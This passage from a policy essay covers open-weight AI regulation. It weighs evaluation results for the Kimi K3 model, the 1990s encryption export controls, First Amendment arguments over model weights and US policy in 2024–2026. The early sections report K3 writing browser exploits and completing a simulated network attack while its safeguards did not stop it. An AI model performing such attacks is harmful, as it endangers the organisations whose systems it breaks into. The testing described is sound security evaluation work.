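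Ball was close to Bankston on the principle, since Bankston also accepts that restrictions may become necessary. Ball's economic complaint was separate, and his employer had an obvious interest in it. He also claimed that Chinese companies publish weights because few people would pay for their models. But Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, reported that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after the launch because it lacked the computing power to serve them. The closed companies also disagreed among themselves. According to Caixin's *开闭源之争再起* (2026), OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting open models, organised by Nvidia's founder Jensen Huang, and Anthropic refused.

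Better evidence came from the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked K3 to write working attacks exploiting 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, the most serious result, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

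The testers also put K3 inside a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route through it, so attacking it was far easier than attacking a well-run company. The security firm Irregular got similar results. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open-weight models, but records no verified success on the harder set of tasks.

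TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot has since released the weights. How much danger they add depends on what they are compared with.

| Baseline | Evidence on K3 | Added danger |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed models with safeguards switched off | K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, they averaged 28.5 | Little |
| Closed models as the public gets them | K3 attempted the attacks; nobody tested how often the closed models' safeguards would have prevented them | Possibly large |
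| GLM-5.2, the earlier open-weight leader | 17 steps against 11 | Moderate |
| Web search | No direct test, but a search engine can't carry out an attack | Probably large |

The last comparison undermines an important premise from 2024, that a chatbot mostly repeats what a patient person would find online. Bankston and CDT could argue this then, but the argument doesn't cover a model that breaks into a network by itself.

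Their point about defenders has held up better. Anyone allowed to use the best closed models for security work has stronger tools than an attacker who relies on K3. But if open-weight models trail by only about four months, defenders have little time to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers catch up.

The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A single developer can reasonably compare its model with the open weights already available, because keeping its own model closed won't remove the others. A government that could stop every developer should instead measure the combined effect of all releases against a world without open weights. The United States is in neither position. It can restrict American developers but can't stop Moonshot from publishing, so an American rule would prevent only the danger that American weights add to that of Chinese ones. In 2026 that added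 danger was probably small, though it would grow if American companies began to publish models as capable as their best closed ones, or if China agreed to restrict its own.

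## What government may do about open weights: free speech, encryption and monitoring

Even where open weights add real danger, the First Amendment limits the American government's power to stop people from publishing. Bankston bases much of his view of those limits, and of whether restrictions would work, on a 1990s dispute over encryption software.

### The export controls of the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, American law treated encryption products as munitions. Exporting strong ones required a licence, which officials usually refused. The dispute over these export rules ended before Bankston's legal career began. While the FBI was pressing for access to encrypted phones, Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) retold it as a warning in *Doomed to Repeat History?*

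The export rules depended on the length of the encryption key, and in 1994 anything over 40 bits counted as strong. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. The Electronic Frontier Foundation said the government had set the limit at what the National Security Agency could crack. Because of the limit, foreign customers got weakened versions of American products. Some Americans did too, because many companies could not afford to make two versions.

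The results were sometimes absurd. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked whether he could export a cryptography book and a disk containing the code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book but not the disk. The Justice Department spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, the creator of the encryption program PGP, because foreigners had obtained it from the internet, though it had been uploaded only to American sites.

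Foreign companies were selling strong encryption anyway. A 1998 study projected that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The Clinton administration loosened the rules in stages from 1996, and in September 1999 it dropped nearly all restrictions on retail products.

Bankston told Werbach on The Road to Accountable AI that AI presents "a very similar issue". Officials again fear that adversaries will misuse a technology, and the technology is again "literally bits", which a government can't hold back as it could a physical object. He thought restricted weights would probably leak.

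His point about foreign supply fits both disputes too, but the comparison is weaker in other ways. A good programmer could write strong encryption from a published description, while training a leading model takes computing power that few organisations have. A government therefore knows roughly who might publish such a model and can control the chips. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) recommends concentrating on computing hardware for this reason. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

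Encryption also mainly protects its user, and officials mostly feared losing the ability to listen in. But a model such as K3 can carry out an attack. The old controls also partly worked, since they kept strong encryption out of many products for years. Even a few months' delay could be valuable if defenders used it to repair their systems.

### The legal argument against licensing

CDT's legal case against making developers get a licence before they publish weights has four steps.

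1. Source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech.
2. Weights deserve the same protection.
3. A licence requirement is therefore a prior restraint, a rule that stops publication in advance, and courts presume that such rules are unconstitutional.
4. Even if a court applied a gentler test, the government would have to prove that the harm is real and that its remedy is narrow.

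The first step relies on the encryption lawsuits. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Another appeals court had reached a similar conclusion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), after a graduate student sued because he wanted to publish his encryption algorithm. That court compared source code to a mathematician's equations and held that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint.

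These precedents are weaker than they appear in CDT's comments. The *Bernstein* court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its opinion, so the opinion is not binding. CDT quoted a long passage from it and disclosed the withdrawal only in a footnote. The *Junger* court sent its case back to the trial court because the rules had since changed, without deciding whether the government's controls were constitutional. CDT, however, wrote that the court had found that the government had failed to justify the controls.

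In CDT's third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court agreed that code was speech but still upheld an order barring the publisher from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. So the cases give good support for treating source code as speech, but much less for the idea that the government can't restrict it.

Bankston has a stronger legal case on prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's appeal to national security. CDT thought a licensing scheme would almost certainly fail without clear criteria, deadlines for decisions and prompt review by a court. It stressed that prior restraints do irreversible damage to speech. But publishing dangerous weights is also irreversible, and a judge would have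 to balance the two harms.

The *Junger* court described the gentler test, intermediate scrutiny, which applies when a rule targets what code does rather than what it expresses. The government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will materially reduce them. This requirement is close to Bankston's marginal-risk test. CDT argued that a rule based on the computing power used in training would do poorly under intermediate scrutiny, because computing power doesn't clearly correspond to any particular danger.

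The evidence about K3 would make real harm easier to prove today, at least for hacking. But while comparable Chinese weights are free to download, it would be harder to show that an American restriction would reduce that harm, so Bankston's practical point about foreign supply is also a legal argument.

### Are weights speech?

The second step is the weakest. The *Bernstein* and *Junger* courts both thought it important that some people can read source code, but CDT admitted that nobody can read weights this way. It compared them to a very complex database that only a machine can read.

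CDT nevertheless argued that weights are "not only expressive but uniquely so", because they reflect an enormous amount of human language and anyone with the right software can use them to produce an enormous range of text. CDT added that Americans have a right to receive information as well as to speak, so a model's output might be protected even if neither the developer nor the model counts as its speaker.

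This argument relies on what people can make with the weights rather than on the weights themselves. A piano can produce a vast range of music, but that doesn't make the piano a composition. CDT's comparison of weights to a database is a better argument, since the Supreme Court has treated even dry data about doctors' prescriptions as speech. Researchers also publish weights to share scientific results, and other researchers learn from studying them.

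A week after CDT filed its comments, Rozenshtein (2024) made the main case against its position in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argued that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, while weights mostly work as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes weights, and that leading experts took months to begin interpreting the weights of one medium-sized model. That is a good reason to doubt that publishing weights is like publishing an essay, although the experts did learn something from the weights.

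Rozenshtein's later work with Nobel and Sharma is more cautious. They call it an open question whether courts would protect weights, but expect any export ban on open-weight models to meet "formidable First Amendment barriers".

Scholars disagree just as much about a model's output. In *Intentionally Unintentional*, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue that models have no intentions, so their output isn't speech and nobody has a free speech right to receive it. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, replies that Americans have a right to encounter ideas from any source. Salib takes a middle position, arguing that a model's output is not protected speech, but that the First Amendment still protects tools that help people speak and listen, such as loudspeakers, though less strongly than it protects speech. Salib's position seems to fit open weights best. Under it, a court would have to examine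 a broad ban, but would not automatically treat a licence requirement as a prior restraint.

Courts have not settled the matter since CDT filed its comments. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024), a Supreme Court majority said that social media companies exercise protected editorial judgement when they choose which posts to show. Paradis (2024) applied the decision to language models, and Barthold extends it to AI companies' choices of training data, aims and safeguards. That reasoning suits a company running its own chatbot better than one publishing weights, because people who download the weights can undo the company's choices. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered in a separate opinion whether the protection still applies when a company leaves the judgement to an AI tool.

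In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida ruled on a request to dismiss a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, brought by the mother of a boy who had killed himself. The judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The ruling binds no other court. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* observes that rules on when to protect machine-made work have been developing in copyright law for nearly a decade, while the question remains unanswered in First Amendment law.

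### Which rules are safest?

CDT did not claim that the First Amendment rules out all regulation. It ranked the options from the most constitutionally doubtful to the least.

| Measure | Constitutional concern | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before publication | Very serious | Clear criteria, deadlines and court review |
| Compulsory disclosure | Varies with who must disclose what | Covering only commercial publishers and plain facts, and reporting to a regulator instead of the public |
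| Compulsory risk assessment | Serious if it covers what a model may say | Covering only what a model can do |
| Rules for particular uses, such as hiring or lending | Small | Applying existing civil rights law |

CDT saw even less difficulty with setting standards for the models government agencies buy, or with prosecuting people who use a model to commit crimes.

The ranking makes legal sense, but it favours measures that take effect after publication, when nobody can recall the weights. The threat of later punishment may deter a company with assets to lose, but it will do little to stop someone who downloads the model and attacks a hospital from abroad. CDT recognised part of this problem. It warned that courts might treat compulsory disclosure before a release as an informal prior restraint, but said the government might justify the requirement as the only way to learn of a serious risk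 in time.

### Monitoring instead of restriction

CDT wanted the government to improve its measurements first. It told NTIA that there was no agreement yet on what an AI audit should test, and that existing tests might not predict what happens when people use a model. It asked for steady investment in testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CDT also said the government should watch the market and consider what information it needs from developers, so that it would notice if an open-weight model crossed a threshold of material marginal risk.

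Until then, CDT preferred enforcing existing law where people use models. A lender that uses a biased model is already subject to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a landlord to the Fair Housing Act. CDT thought this would work better than testing models for fairness in advance, because a model that looks fair in isolation can produce unfair results in a particular product. It recommended that developers take voluntary precautions, such as letting researchers test a model before release and holding back risky capabilities until they have been studied further.

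This kind of enforcement works much better against discriminatory lenders, whom regulators can find, than against anonymous hackers. CDT's monitoring proposal also left out the most important details: how much added risk would cross the threshold and what the government should do next. Two officials could therefore read the same test results and disagree about whether it was time to act.

NTIA published its own report on 30 July 2024, advising the president to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. It considered the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It wanted the government to collect more evidence, judge it against thresholds for particular risks, and act if necessary, possibly by restricting access to weights.

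Bankston agreed with this advice, which he compared to a doctor's "watchful waiting." He told Werbach that NTIA saw no significant marginal risk, which was slightly stronger than NTIA's conclusion. CDT and NTIA agreed on better tests, continued monitoring and no immediate restrictions, but NTIA was more explicit about what might follow.

By Bankston's account, the only source NTIA cited more often than CDT's comments was the marginal-risk paper he had co-written. But the agreement doesn't prove that CDT persuaded NTIA, because the agency had raised the same comparison in its own questions and received hundreds of other comments.

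### From American weights to Chinese ones

The Biden administration came closest to controlling weights in January 2025, when it imposed export controls on certain advanced closed models but explicitly exempted open-weight models. Nobel and colleagues explain that officials thought restricting open-weight models would hurt American research more than it would help security. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, and its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for government investment in open models.

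By then, some politicians were more worried about Americans using Chinese models. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a bill to cut American AI off from China. Nobel and colleagues considered it practically impossible to enforce once weights were online. The Commerce Department also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), drawing on Axios reporting.

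The announcement of K3 in July 2026 revived the idea of a ban. Officials looked for measures short of a ban to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, including cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that both would benefit from tighter scrutiny of them.

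Microsoft (2026) published what appears to be the text of the industry letter that OpenAI signed. The letter argues that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem, not on one leading model. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* reports that the letter had more than 200 signatories and that Anthropic also opposed a ban. Anthropic instead proposed controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and required safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model.

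Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report comparing Chinese models to the cheap Huawei equipment that American telephone companies had bought and later had to remove at great public expense. The report's first recommendations are to build an American alternative and find out which models are running in the United States. Bankston had also called for strong American open models and for monitoring how people use models, though he did not single out Chinese ones for monitoring.

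The administration was also considering whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters' story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the disclosure requirement had much support.

Bankston has made no known public statement about open weights after October 2024, so his opinion of these proposals is unknown. Under CDT's ranking, the disclosure rule would probably be the easiest to defend because it would require businesses to state a plain fact, although a court might object if its real purpose were to shame them. Anthropic's proposal would be a form of disclosure if it only required developers to test a model and report the results, but it would be a licence if the model had to pass a test before publication.

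Foreign companies abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the case against a ban on Chinese weights would rest on Americans' right to receive information. CDT cited *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) for that right, but the government won that case and kept a Belgian Marxist scholar out of the country. The Supreme Court also deferred to the government on national security in January 2025, when it upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. Its main reason was that the app could collect Americans' data for China. That reason is much weaker for a model that runs on an American company's own computers and need not send any data back.
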